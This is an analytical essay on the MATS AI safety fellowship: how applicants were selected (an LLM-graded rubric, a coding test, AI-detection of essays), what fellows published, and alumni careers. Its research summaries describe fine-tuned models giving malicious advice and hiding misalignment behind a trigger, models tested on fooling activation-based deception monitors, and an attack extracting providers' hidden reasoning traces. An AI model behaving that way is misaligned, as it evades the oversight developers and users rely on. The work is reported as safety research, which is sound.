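Most of what is known about selection at MATS comes from MATS (2026), an unsigned set of 31 short analyses dated 10 May 2026. The analyses use internal application data and mentors' ratings of fellows, and one title refers to "our composite", so the work almost certainly came from inside MATS. MATS does not seem to have commented on it publicly. The technical notes in MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* mention a CLAUDE.md file, which gives instructions to Anthropic's coding agent, so an AI agent probably did much of the analysis. The numbers are unusually detailed for this field, but some of the conclusions don't match them.

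Before summer 2026, each stream at MATS reviewed its own applicants. That became harder as applications rose, from 878 to about 2,200 over four cohorts according to MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*. For summer 2026, MATS therefore first reviewed all applicants centrally, using a language model for much of the grading.

The first stage was a form about the applicant's background and motivation. The language model rejected only the roughly one in ten applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard. In the second stage, it scored the remaining 1,991 against a rubric, and MATS used the scores to decide who could apply to particular streams. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the number who could apply as 804. The summary elsewhere in the analysis gives about 600, which is closer to the 638 on the empirical track, where fellows run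 experiments on AI models.

Mentors took over in the third stage. They considered 519 people further, for example through an interview or a work test (a sample of the kind of task a fellow would do), and ranked 189 as people they would like to work with. MATS made offers to 126 of these and put the other 63 on a waitlist. The waitlisted applicants could also serve as a comparison group for studying how the program affects people's careers.

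The language model also advised each stream on its applicants. MATS's *A7 — How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* reports that the model had recommended 98% of the applicants whom streams went on to rank. But it recommended 91% of all applicants, so choosing the same number at random would have included about 91% of the ranked ones. The advice was still of some use, since streams ranked about 6% of the applicants the model strongly recommended, 2% of those it mildly recommended and under 1% of those it advised against. However, mentors could see the advice, so some of them may have followed it.

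### Scoring one applicant

The rubric produced a single number, the composite. For the empirical track the formula was:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The technical execution score was 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. MATS multiplied the research score by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they wanted, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant.

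Consider a hypothetical applicant, a physicist whose research is adjacent to AI safety. The composite score runs from 0 to 4, and we assume each part does too. She scores 3 for research skills, 2 for machine-learning engineering, 3 for software engineering, 4 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills.

- Research skills: 3 × 0.85 = 2.55
- Technical execution: (0.50 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.20 × 4) = 2.70
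- Composite: (0.50 × 2.55) + (0.35 × 2.70) + (0.15 × 3) = 2.67

Empirical applicants who reached the mentors scored 2.46 on average, so she would probably get through. If the language model had rated her research as distant, she would have scored 2.30. An extra point for software engineering would add only about 0.1. For someone changing fields, the score depends heavily on how relevant the grader rates their old field.

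According to MATS's *B5 — Does the policy/governance rubric work?*, the rubric for policy applicants replaced technical execution with analytical communication and had separate criteria for the relevance of their research to policy and to technical work.

MATS chose the empirical weights by judgment. Its *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* tests them using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom they didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Among people who reached the mentors, the composite has an AUC of 0.67. Giving all five parts equal weight does just as well, at 0.68. The weights that fit the data best reach 0.71, a small improvement that might disappear in another cohort. Those weights give mathematics more than three times its current weight and machine-learning engineering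 none.

These tests show which applicants mentors choose, who may not be the ones who do good research. Among all empirical applicants, including those who never reached a mentor, the composite's AUC was 0.82. That figure is partly circular because a low composite usually kept an applicant from reaching any mentor.

### The coding test

The analysis's best-known finding concerns a coding test from the company CodeSignal, which MATS used in the same form for three cohorts before summer 2026. The table combines MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* and *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*. Mentors rated the fellows on subject knowledge, how well they carried out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to MATS's mission.

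| MATS cohort | Coding test: AUC for admission | Coding test: correlation with mentors' ratings | Variation in ratings explained by all application features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.71 | −0.11 (57 fellows) | 8% |
| 8.0 | 0.70 | −0.18 (70 fellows) | 34% |
| 9.0 | 0.78 | +0.02 (71 fellows) | 26% |

MATS applicants with high scores on the coding test were more likely to get in, but as fellows they got no better ratings than the others. The analysis therefore recommends that MATS drop the test or give it less weight.

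The last column compares the ratings with several features at once, such as education, publications and reviewers' scores. The text states that these features explain less than 25% of the variation in every cohort, but its own table gives 34% and 26% for two of the three. Those two figures are probably too high, because with about seven features and only 55 to 67 fellows, random numbers in place of the features would explain 11–13% of the variation on average.

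### Why a useful test can look useless

The analysis could only compare coding scores with mentors' ratings for applicants who got in, because nobody rates the work of rejected applicants. This makes a good test look worse than it is. Someone admitted despite a poor coding score must have had another strength, such as excellent research. If that strength makes up for the weaker coding, mentors will rate fellows with low and high coding scores about equally.

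A simple model shows how strong the effect can be. Each applicant has a test score T and a score M for all their other merits. The two scores are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. The program admits the top 5.5% on T + M.

Most of those admitted are only just above the cutoff, so T + M varies much less among them than among all applicants. Its variance falls from 2 to about 0.28. The variance of T − M stays at 2, because the program did not select on the difference. From these two numbers:

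- variance of T among those admitted = (0.28 + 2) / 4 = 0.57
- covariance of T and M among those admitted = (0.28 − 2) / 4 = −0.43

The two scores were unrelated among applicants, but they are strongly negatively correlated among those admitted. Suppose a fellow's true performance is aT + M, where T is the test score, M is the other score, and a is how much the tested skill matters compared with everything else. Among those admitted, the covariance between performance and the test score is 0.57a − 0.43, which is zero when a is about 0.75. The test then shows no correlation with performance among the people admitted, even though its correlation among all applicants is 0.6, which is high for a hiring test.

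If the test were useless (a = 0), the correlation among those admitted in the model would be about −0.75, because high scorers would tend to have less of what matters. Mentors' ratings are noisy, so the real figure would be closer to zero, but it should still be negative.

MATS relied on the test less than equal weights would imply. Equal weights would give the test an AUC of about 0.9 for admission, but the data show 0.70–0.78. Matching those figures requires giving the test roughly 0.4 to 0.6 times the weight of everything else. The correlation among fellows then disappears when a is between about 0.3 and 0.5, which would make the test a moderately good predictor among all applicants.

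The detailed ratings fit this explanation. In the first two cohorts, fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings for commitment to MATS's mission, with correlations of −0.29 and −0.33. The correlations between coding scores and ratings for carrying out research were much closer to zero. You would expect this pattern if some fellows were admitted for their coding and others for their commitment. But the same pattern might exist among applicants in general, and with so few fellows, each correlation could easily be off by 0.2 or more.

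So the data don't show whether the coding test is useful. The same problem affects the analysis's broader conclusion that selecting people from applications is "fundamentally noisy", since all of the features would probably predict more among applicants than among fellows. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, by the same author, acknowledges this problem for a different test, warning that the people who took it had all passed several earlier stages.

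A better argument for dropping the test is that it added little for the time it took. MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that in summer 2026, when MATS used a custom version, adding the test score to the composite raised the AUC for predicting which applicants were ranked only from 0.68 to 0.69. MATS has still kept some form of coding assessment, and it told empirical applicants for winter 2027 to expect one lasting three to five hours.

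MATS could get a clearer answer by admitting a few people at random from just below the cutoff. It did something similar on a small scale in summer 2026, when it advanced 14 applicants to mentors for their top coding scores after they had failed the normal review. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that mentors ranked five of them, compared with none of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced normally. But this comparison is too generous to the first group, which had an average composite score of 2.55, compared with 0.06 for the second. Mentors' later ratings of the work of any of the five who joined will be more informative.

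### Interviews and work trials

An effective altruism group at Yale was similarly surprised to find that its interview scores were a poor guide to how involved people later became in the group. McCurdy and Woodside compared the two across four rounds of the group's introductory discussion course in 2019 and 2020, and found correlations of −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07. The group stopped using the scores to choose between applicants and planned to accept everyone who met a basic standard.

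One reader objected that professional basketball players' heights don't predict their pay very well either, yet teams are right to choose tall players. McCurdy and Woodside replied that in some rounds they had admitted most of the people they interviewed. In both spring rounds, for example, they interviewed 22 people and took about 15. The objection is therefore weaker for Yale than for MATS, which rejects more than nine in ten applicants. But with only about 15 people in a round, the Yale group could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

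A student group in London tried interviews in which applicants discussed a text or problem together. Scores from these interviews predicted how well people contributed to later discussions, while most scores from the written application predicted little. The numbers were small here too, but it makes sense that watching applicants in a discussion would work better than reading about their past achievements.

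Programs can test applicants' research ability by having them do research. MATS (2025) separately advertised one mentor's stream in the summer 2026 round, which invited about 32 people to a five-week online program from 2 February to 6 March and planned to take about eight of them into the main fellowship. Over five weeks, a mentor can see how someone reacts when an experiment fails, which an essay can't show. MATS chose its first fellows similarly, through a six-week trial in 2021.

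The summer 2026 data also suggest that seeing someone's work firsthand can reveal ability that the rubric misses. Of 23 applicants who had trained with one mentor, 14 failed the central review, but mentors still ranked eight of those 14. The mentor who trained them may simply have preferred familiar people, so this doesn't prove that the rubric was wrong.

Work trials take up a lot of applicants' time. If all 32 people finish the online program, 24 of them will spend five weeks on it without getting a fellowship place, though they presumably learn something. Shorter tests also add up. At least 80 people completed a five-hour take-home test for the stream that Anthropic and OpenAI share at MATS and were rejected from it, which comes to at least 400 hours of work. MATS pays shortlisted Residency applicants for their work tests, a good practice that other programs could copy.

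The applicant who got into OpenAI's stream spent 35 to 40 hours on the process, including 20 to 25 writing about 4,500 words for the nine streams. They thought three to five streams would have been enough. Their coding score was 435 out of 600, apparently near the bottom. Their CV showed no machine learning experience, but it included three research papers, one co-written with a well-known mathematician. The applicant believed their essay for OpenAI was the main reason they got an interview.

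### Applications written with AI

MATS checked applicants' answers with Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. According to MATS's *B7 — Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, 37% of the applicants it checked had at least one answer flagged as likely AI-generated. On the question with the most responses, mentors ranked 5.1% of applicants whose answer was flagged and 9.7% of those whose answer looked human. Reviewers may have marked down text that sounded like AI, or the flagged answers may have been worse.

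MATS now forbids applicants to use a language model to write any part of an application unless a form or work test explicitly allows it, and may disqualify those who do. The analysis had recommended a more explicit policy, partly so that everyone would know the rules. The ban is sensible even though MATS uses a language model to grade the answers, because MATS wants to know how applicants think and can learn little about that from an AI-written essay.

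Enforcing the rule fairly is harder. According to the analysis, Pangram can make mistakes, especially with people who write in a second language and use AI to correct their English. Because MATS recruits internationally, this could affect many applicants. A detector's score should not be enough to reject someone. Asking about the essay in an interview would be a better check, and OpenAI's interviewer did discuss the successful applicant's answer.

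Take-home tests are also vulnerable to cheating with AI. In summer 2026, 393 empirical applicants took a test of research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* shows that mentors ranked 47% of those with the top grade and 12% of those with the bottom grade. MATS marked another 24 people as having cheated with AI. Their average score was 64.2, compared with 64.4 for the top grade. If MATS doesn't notice the cheating, it could easily mistake a language model's research taste for an applicant's. Supervised tests and live conversations are therefore likely to become more important.

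### References and people without contacts

Applicants to MATS can name two referees. MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee from an AI safety organization and 7.2% of those without one. The gap was smaller for every other type of referee. When the referee was an academic in AI or machine learning, for example, the figures were 11.3% with and 7.1% without. Applicants with a referee from a safety organization were 11% of all applicants and 26% of those ranked.

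Giving weight to references from safety researchers is a problem for a program that says it welcomes people with no experience in AI safety. A student in Berkeley or London may be more likely to meet a safety researcher than an equally capable student in Nairobi. Applicants who have been through SPAR or AI Safety Camp may also be able to name a project leader as a reference, so one program's selection decisions can affect who gets into the next.

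Mentors have good reasons to take these references seriously, since a referee who does safety research can judge whether someone is good at it and has often seen them work. In the one cohort with data, MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that the 32 fellows with a referee from a safety organization got an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the other 54. This is some evidence against mentors giving too much credit for contacts, which should have led fellows with these referees to do worse than the others. But the difference is small, and mentors may have rated people from their own circles more kindly.

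Information about the referee did not help predict ratings once the reviewers' scores were taken into account. The analysis still recommends making these referees more visible to mentors. That seems like a mistake, because it would make things harder for outsiders without telling mentors much new. Mentors would learn more from what a referee says about the applicant's work than from where the referee is employed.

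Outsiders can apply again. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 15.2% of people who had applied to MATS before and 6.2% of first-time applicants, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. Among empirical applicants who reached the mentors, the rates were 25.9% and 14.6%, even though the two groups had almost the same average composite. These figures conflict with the analysis's own interpretation, which attributes most of the gap to the early stages and suggests that mentors saw little difference between the two groups. Some returning applicants had probably come close the first time, so they may already have been stronger. Others may have done research between applications, which would have given them more to write about and perhaps a better referee.

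## The research fellows produce and the topics they choose

MATS fellows have helped write more than 215 publications in four years, and other researchers have cited that work more than 17,000 times. Newcomers can clearly produce research that others use. These totals are weaker evidence of how good a typical project is, or how much of the work the fellows did themselves.

### Papers, citations and acceptances

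MATS's totals grew quickly during 2026. The middle row of the table comes from a MATS announcement on DMANET (2026), a mailing list for mathematicians and computer scientists.

| Source | Publications | Citations | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, call for summer 2026 | 150+ | 7,400+ | 37 |
| DMANET, June 2026 | 200+ | 12,300+ | – |
| MATS, home page, November 2026 | 215+ | 17,000+ | 59 |

An h-index of 59 means that 59 papers have at least 59 citations each and none of the others has more than 59. The other 156 or so papers therefore have at most 156 × 59 = 9,204 citations between them. That leaves at least 7,800 for the top 59, or 46% of the total, and the real share is probably much higher. The average is 79 citations per paper, so the other 156 or so, nearly three-quarters of the papers, are all below average.

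A paper counts towards the total even if only one of its authors was a fellow. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which found that five AI assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, has 19 authors. MATS lists one of them, Meg Tong, as a fellow. Another fellow, Hoagy Cunningham, is the first of five authors on a 2023 paper about splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Each paper counts as one publication, although Cunningham's share of the work was probably much larger than Tong's.

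Figures for individual fellows avoid some of these problems. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, one of the selection analyses from May 2026, counts the fellows with at least one publication. It groups them by the last phase they took part in, so readers can separate those who did an extension from those who left after the main program.

| Round | Published, main program only | Published, with extension |
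|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 | 19 of 25 |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 | 31 of 33 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 | 37 of 46 |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 | 47 of 75 |

Over the four rounds, 75% of extension fellows had published, compared with 59% of the others. The extra months must help, but MATS also gives extensions to people whose projects are going well, so some of the gap is a selection effect. The summer 2025 fellows had less than a year to publish, so their lower rates don't mean that the research got worse. Only 12 of the 87 fellows from the following winter had a publication when MATS did the count.

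A publication can be anything from a blog post to a paper at a leading conference. Conferences such as NeurIPS also host workshops, which usually accept shorter or less finished papers after a lighter review. Going by the percentages MATS gives for each round, about 68 of 106 respondents to a 2025 survey of its alumni reported a publication of some kind, and about 35 reported a paper at a top conference. Successful alumni were probably more likely to answer. MATS says fellows typically have a major conference paper by the end of an extension, but about 15 of the 36 respondents from the three extensions before summer 2025 had one. Some of the 36 were just finishing, so the rate may have risen since.

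LASR Labs requires every team to write a paper, which makes its acceptance rate easier to interpret. Robertson (2024), in *[AI safety research programme] LASR Labs*, reported that four of the five groups in 2023 had papers accepted, but that figure combines NeurIPS workshops with ICLR, another leading conference. LASR Labs reports that NeurIPS accepted half of the papers from its spring 2025 cohort. Its teams had three papers in the main NeurIPS program that year, and the conference chose one for a talk, which few papers receive. The 2025 result is more impressive than the 2023 one despite the lower percentage.

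Older figures from MATS are less precise, partly because only 16 to 18 of the 36 fellows in its April–July 2024 extension answered the surveys. MATS reported that 75% of the fellows had published their work in some form, including posts and code. It also gave a figure of 57% for conference or peer-reviewed papers, but described this in one place as a share of the published work and in another as a share of the whole cohort. Depending on which is right, either 43% or 57% of the fellows had such a paper. The fellows were split evenly among those who fell short of their goals, met them and exceeded them.

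In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed 72 alumni of its first four programs and found that 68% had published alignment research, most often as a post on the discussion site LessWrong. MATS reports that for 78% of respondents, the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Combining the two answers makes the result look stronger than it is, because "possibly" is a weak claim. Some alumni also said MATS had brought a publication forward, 10% by more than six months and 14% by one to six months.

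### Recent projects

In Anthropic's subliminal learning and blackmail experiments, fellows put models in unusual situations and found alarming behavior. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from MATS, describes a similar experiment, and ARENA participants now study the effect named after the paper. Eight researchers, including the MATS fellow Daniel Tan, trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. Some of the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and said that AI should enslave humans.

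The team also tried to find out what caused the change. When they altered the training data so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared, so the code alone was not enough to cause it. In another experiment, they trained a model to write insecure code only when a prompt contained a trigger, and the model was misaligned only when the trigger was present. A tester who didn't know the trigger would have missed the problem. The models did not misbehave every time, and the team left a full explanation for later work.

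Two other fellows, Alexander Panfilov and Joachim Schaeffer, helped find a security flaw in how AI companies hide their models' step-by-step reasoning. The companies return the reasoning to customers as encrypted text, which the customer's software sends back with the next request. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), the team passed a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, which wrote it out in plain text. This worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The team also decoded about 315,000 blocks of reasoning that developers had posted online without knowing what was in them, and recovered 182 passwords or other credentials. According to the abstract on MATS's research page, the team disclosed the flaw responsibly and proposed fixes.

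*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) is aimed at governments. An agreement to limit AI training would need a way to catch secret training runs without relying on the word of the computers' owners. Training repeats the same steps, so a data center's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. The fellows Tom Kimpson and Emlyn Graham, with Mauricio Baker, wrote a program that follows this rhythm even as its speed drifts. In simulations, it caught at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

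The team then tried eight ways of hiding the training. Only one worked, which was to vary the amount of computation in each step drastically. The program then missed the training in up to 73% of five-minute checks, but over a full day it still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small tests, hiding the training this way also required roughly two to four times as much computing power to produce an equally good model. The obvious next step is to test the detection method in a real data center, where other equipment could disturb the signal.

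Some of the most useful fellowship papers weaken an earlier claim. Researchers had disagreed about whether language models can control their own internal activity, which matters because some safety monitors look for deception in that activity. Davide Baldelli, a MATS fellow, and three co-authors showed ten models a score based on their activity and asked them to raise or lower it by writing sentences. Some models did this quite well, but the scores moved just as much when a second model wrote the sentences, so the result did not show that a model had any special control over itself.

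Baldelli's team then fixed the sentence in advance so that the models could not change the score by choosing different words. Only three of the ten models still showed a consistent effect, and it was small. In another test, with a deception monitor, no model learned to lower its score. If the team had stopped after the first experiment, they could have reported a much more dramatic result.

Another fellow, Mohammad Omar Khursheed, followed up on a finding by Anthropic researchers that explaining the reasons behind a model's rules could help good behavior carry over to new situations. Khursheed and two co-authors trained a small model on two versions of the same rules, one of which justified them by appeal to a value. They then rewarded the model for breaking the rules and found little difference between the versions. The model and training differed from Anthropic's, so this isn't a failed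 replication, but it suggests that explaining the rules may not protect a model from bad incentives later.

### How mentors determine the topics

The mentors a program accepts largely determine what its fellows can work on. MATS describes a "chain of trust", in which it chooses advisers who help choose mentors, and the mentors choose fellows. For winter 2024–25, MATS expected to take 80 fellows, but the 87 people who applied to mentor asked for 223. Twelve advisers rated the applicants out of ten. MATS generally accepted those who averaged at least seven. It added some who scored between five and seven to widen the range of research, partly because it thought its advisers might be biased.

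MATS at first published statistics about the advisers' backgrounds but not their names, because it thought anonymity would make their ratings more honest. After a reader objected that the statistics gave outsiders no way to check the advisers' judgment, MATS named ten of the 12. At least five of the ten have mentored at MATS: Marius Hobbhahn, Neel Nanda, Ethan Perez, Lee Sharkey and Buck Shlegeris. Hobbhahn is also a former fellow. MATS excluded advisers' ratings of themselves, but people who have built a career on one approach may still prefer applicants who share it. Six of the 12 advisers worked on control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and only one worked on agent foundations.

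Employers also influence the topics. According to MATS, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and other organizations pitched ideas in summer 2026 at the session where fellows in its Anthropic stream choose projects. Fellows could also pitch their own. MATS's figures for winter 2023–24 imply that about a third of that round's fellows had a mentor at a frontier lab. A single large employer can supply many more projects than a university professor with one or two fellows.

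The next table shows how MATS's research changed between summer 2023 and summer 2026. It uses a summary from MATS for 2023 and MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* for 2026.

| Round | Unit | Interpretability | Evaluations and demonstrations | Oversight and control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Final projects | About 20%, mechanistic only | About 33% | Not given |
| Winter 2023–24 | Fellows' research | 44% | 18% | 17% |
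| Summer 2024, planned | Fellows' research | 35% | 17% | 27% |
| Winter 2024–25 | Fellows | 23% | 22% | 31% |
| Summer 2026 | 34 empirical streams | 24% | 32% | 38% |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others because it counts one stream under two topics and leaves out theory, most policy work, and Nanda's interpretability stream, which has its own selection process.

After its winter 2023–24 round, MATS announced that it would make its research less dominated by interpretability and introduce an advisory board to help choose mentors. MATS says the winter 2024–25 round had more work on evaluations, oversight and control as a result. Interpretability's share fell by almost half within a year, so a popular topic can lose its dominance even when former fellows become mentors.

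But the three topics together made up 79% of the research in winter 2023–24 and occupied 76% of fellows a year later, so MATS had mostly moved places from one kind of technical work to two others. In winter 2024–25, only 10% of fellows had a governance mentor, and 13% worked on what MATS called agency, which included agent foundations and cooperation between AI systems.

Applicants' preferences don't seem to explain the change. In 2024, MATS said interpretability still attracted the most interest from applicants. In summer 2026, 604 people applied to at least one of the eight interpretability streams, almost as many as the 627 who applied to at least one of the 13 control and oversight streams. Interpretability mentors ranked 6.8% of their applicants, while control and oversight mentors ranked 9.4%. Fellows would probably have done more interpretability research if they had chosen their topics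 freely.

### Are the topics too narrow?

Akash, who worked in AI policy, argued in 2024 that MATS did not have to take its fellows' interests as given, because it chose the mentors and fellows and could choose people with different interests. He thought MATS had too much interpretability and too little governance, and pointed out that ERA planned to have two-thirds of its fellows work on governance or technical governance. He also argued that a program could do more good by training people for policy, because frontier labs could already attract and pay strong technical researchers, while governments had a harder time doing so.

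MATS replied that it was limited by the supply of mentors. It had approached seven governance and strategy researchers for summer 2023, and only one was interested. It later contacted 25 people and heard from seven more who might mentor. Other fellowships, including GovAI, Horizon and ERA, were already using many of the available people, and some policy researchers may not have wanted to be publicly associated with the alignment community.

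This was a good explanation in early 2024, but a weaker one by the following winter. That round, 15 researchers applied to mentor on governance and 15 on agency, and MATS accepted six from each group. MATS may have been right to reject the others, since a poor mentor can waste a fellow's time, but by then it was choosing among willing mentors. Governance mentors made up 16% of mentors but had only 10% of fellows, because they took fewer fellows each.

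Demand from employers also pushes programs towards experiments. In 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people for MATS, including senior researchers, heads of organizations and funders. They divided researchers into "Connectors", who develop new ideas, "Iterators", who run experiments and quickly decide what to try next, and "Amplifiers", who manage people and projects. Safety teams at frontier labs had a backlog of experiments and mainly wanted Iterators. Small organizations usually had a founder with a vision and did not want another person with one. Funders preferred proposals that built on a few existing research directions to many speculative new ones.

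MATS concluded from these interviews that it should favor Iterators, who were also easier to identify and train. That was reasonable advice for helping fellows find work, but existing employers are a poor guide to which new directions the field needs, because most were founded to pursue an older one. One reader compared the interviews to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Another pointed out that if 100 people already work on a topic, the next person will probably add less. One author replied that each research agenda could probably use more than 100 extra Iterators if it had enough managers and money.

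The more serious criticism is that experiments on current models may not help with much more capable ones. MATS's theory track is based on the assumption that larger versions of today's experiments won't settle some of the hardest questions about agency and trust. For example, a test might show that a model obeys its supervisor today, but not whether it would keep obeying if it became able to deceive the supervisor without getting caught.

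Ryan Kidd said on The Cognitive Revolution that the main strategy against this problem is to build an AI system that can speed up alignment research before anyone builds something more dangerous. He said most of the field's money and people support this. If it works, research that would take humans decades could be finished much sooner, and studying how to control current models is a sensible way to prepare. Opponents think any AI capable of doing the research would already be too dangerous to use. Kidd thought AI coding agents had disproved this for software engineering, but acknowledged that alignment might require much better research judgment.

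Even supporters of Kidd's strategy have a reason to fund some theory, because someone has to choose which questions to give the AI and recognize a good answer. Kidd compares MATS to an index fund that holds many kinds of research, plus a few "moonshots". One theory stream studies what would make an AI system's interests matter morally, and another studies how intelligent agents model, threaten or merge with each other. PIBBSS and Iliad widen the range by recruiting from other sciences and mathematics. MATS fellows have also worked on forecasting, and two were on the team that built a quantitative model of when AI might surpass human abilities (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2025).

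These alternatives are still much smaller than MATS's empirical track, which MATS calls its largest and the most common way into technical AI safety research. Theorists are also at a disadvantage when MATS decides on extensions, because a proof is less likely than an experiment to be finished in 12 weeks. MATS expects many theory fellows to keep refining their results after the program, so reviewers should judge them on whether they have found a promising question and made some progress on it.

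The employment argument for training so many experimenters may also be weakening. According to The Cognitive Revolution, demand was starting to shift away from Iterators by January 2026, as organizations grew and coding agents made experiments easier to run. If this shift continues, fellows who have only carried out a mentor's ideas will have less to offer employers than those who have also learned to choose questions and notice wrong answers.

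## What happens to participants' careers

According to MATS, 80% of alumni who finished the program before 2025 work directly on AI safety or security, and 10% have co-founded a startup in the field. Those figures are high for a program that doesn't require experience in AI safety, but MATS makes offers to only about one applicant in 18, and many of the people it picks would have had a good chance of entering the field anyway.

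### BlueDot's 2022 students

BlueDot Impact's follow-up of its 2022 alignment course is more informative than most because BlueDot also checked what people were doing beforehand. It judged from application forms that 18 of the 342 people it offered places were already working on AI safety. It surveyed the alumni in January 2024, searched LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blogs, and found 123 (36%) who were by then working on AI safety roughly full-time.

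That is an increase of 105 people. Of these, 85 already wanted to work in AI safety when they applied, and BlueDot says the course helped them find good roles sooner. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan. BlueDot compared their old plans with what they did next and with their survey answers. It says in one place that most of the 20 would not be in the field without the course, and in another that none would be.

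If BlueDot is right about all 20, the course added one person to the field for every 17 offers. It may have added fewer, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and could have drawn some of the 20 into AI safety by itself. It may also have added more, because some of the 85 might have given up without the course.

The 342 are also people who received offers, whether or not they finished, so someone who left after a week would count as an alumnus. BlueDot could improve the study by running the same online search for the 108 applicants it rejected. They were presumably weaker candidates on average, so the comparison wouldn't be fair, but it would show how many of them entered the field without taking the course.

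### Surveys of MATS alumni

In 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs, and 72 of about 157 (46%) replied. Of those, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently.

About 85 alumni didn't reply, so the share of all alumni who worked on alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those 85 did, to 90%, if all of them did. People who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, so the true share was probably below the 78% found among those who replied.

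Independent research is also a broad category that can include a year of grant-funded work on an original idea or unpaid work between job applications. MATS reported that 61% of fellows from its April–July 2024 extension were working full-time on AI safety within five months. That figure seems to combine 33% doing independent research, 22% doing PhDs and 6% at technical safety organizations. Another 17% had not found employment. Since only about half of the 36 fellows answered, the 6% was probably one person.

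Alumni who looked for jobs did fairly well. In the larger survey, 54% had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. Only 8% said MATS had not helped them progress.

MATS also asked whether the program had made anything worse. One person thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job. Another said MATS had made them feel out of place in the AI safety community and had slowed their involvement. Someone else probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, but was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better.

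MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. The results favor successful alumni and are inconsistent about employment. The text says 50–80% or more work at AI safety organizations, but the table gives 83–100% for each cohort, or about 95% of the 106 people it covers. The table also shows about 81% working at frontier labs. Both of the table's figures could be right only if at least three-quarters of these respondents were counted as working at both. Some people on labs' safety teams might be, but that many seems very unlikely. Someone probably miscoded the answers.

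The text and table also differ on how MATS helped. According to the text, connections and a stronger résumé dominate the answers, and alumni named skills less often. But in the table, skills come first with 32 mentions, followed by résumé (30), connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). The text's claim may be based on the sum of the last three, which is 75, although one person could give several answers.

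Better skills and a better résumé can affect the field differently. A fellow who learns to run good experiments may do research that nobody else would have done, while a better résumé may only help a fellow get a job that would otherwise have gone to another good applicant. Alumni seem to have gained both. In the 2024 survey, 49% said MATS had improved their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had given them achievements that employers could easily recognize.

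In its call for summer 2026, MATS applied its 80% figure to alumni in general, but it now applies the figure only to those who finished before 2025. The narrower version is fairer, since more recent fellows may still be on an extension. MATS does not explain in either announcement how it calculated the figure.

### Moving from one fellowship to another

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers 647 current and former fellows of nine programs, whom Clay found on LinkedIn. The table, which omits the three smallest groups, shows how many did another fellowship before or after the one listed.

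| Fellowship | People | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |

Clay chose programs that could lead straight to a job and thought it inefficient that more than 10% of fellows went on to another program. A reader answered that some people need three months to change careers and others need six. This seems reasonable, especially for ERA, which suits people who haven't yet chosen a specialty. ERA fellows were about twice as likely to do another program after ERA as before it, while MATS fellows were about twice as likely to do one before MATS as after it.

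The most common moves were between MATS and SPAR and between GovAI and ERA, with 13 people each. Nine people had moved between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA. The real numbers are probably higher, because people often leave less competitive programs off their LinkedIn profiles. Clay also included current fellows, who haven't had time to do another program.

Altogether, 139 of the 647 had done at least one other fellowship. More than one program can count the same person as a success, so adding up the programs' results would overstate how many people they brought into the field.

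Clay also estimated that around 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits. Several readers were surprised by the high figure, and Clay explained that the estimate was quick, relied partly on AI tools, and used no formal definition of AI safety work. The estimate matches MATS's figure, but it could be too high because people who left the field may no longer list a fellowship on LinkedIn, and Clay's search would have missed them.

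### What people in the field say influenced them

In 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks, including those from AI, or seemed likely to do so. It asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list of options. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that 25% named a university group, 20% the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, and 12% effective altruism conferences.

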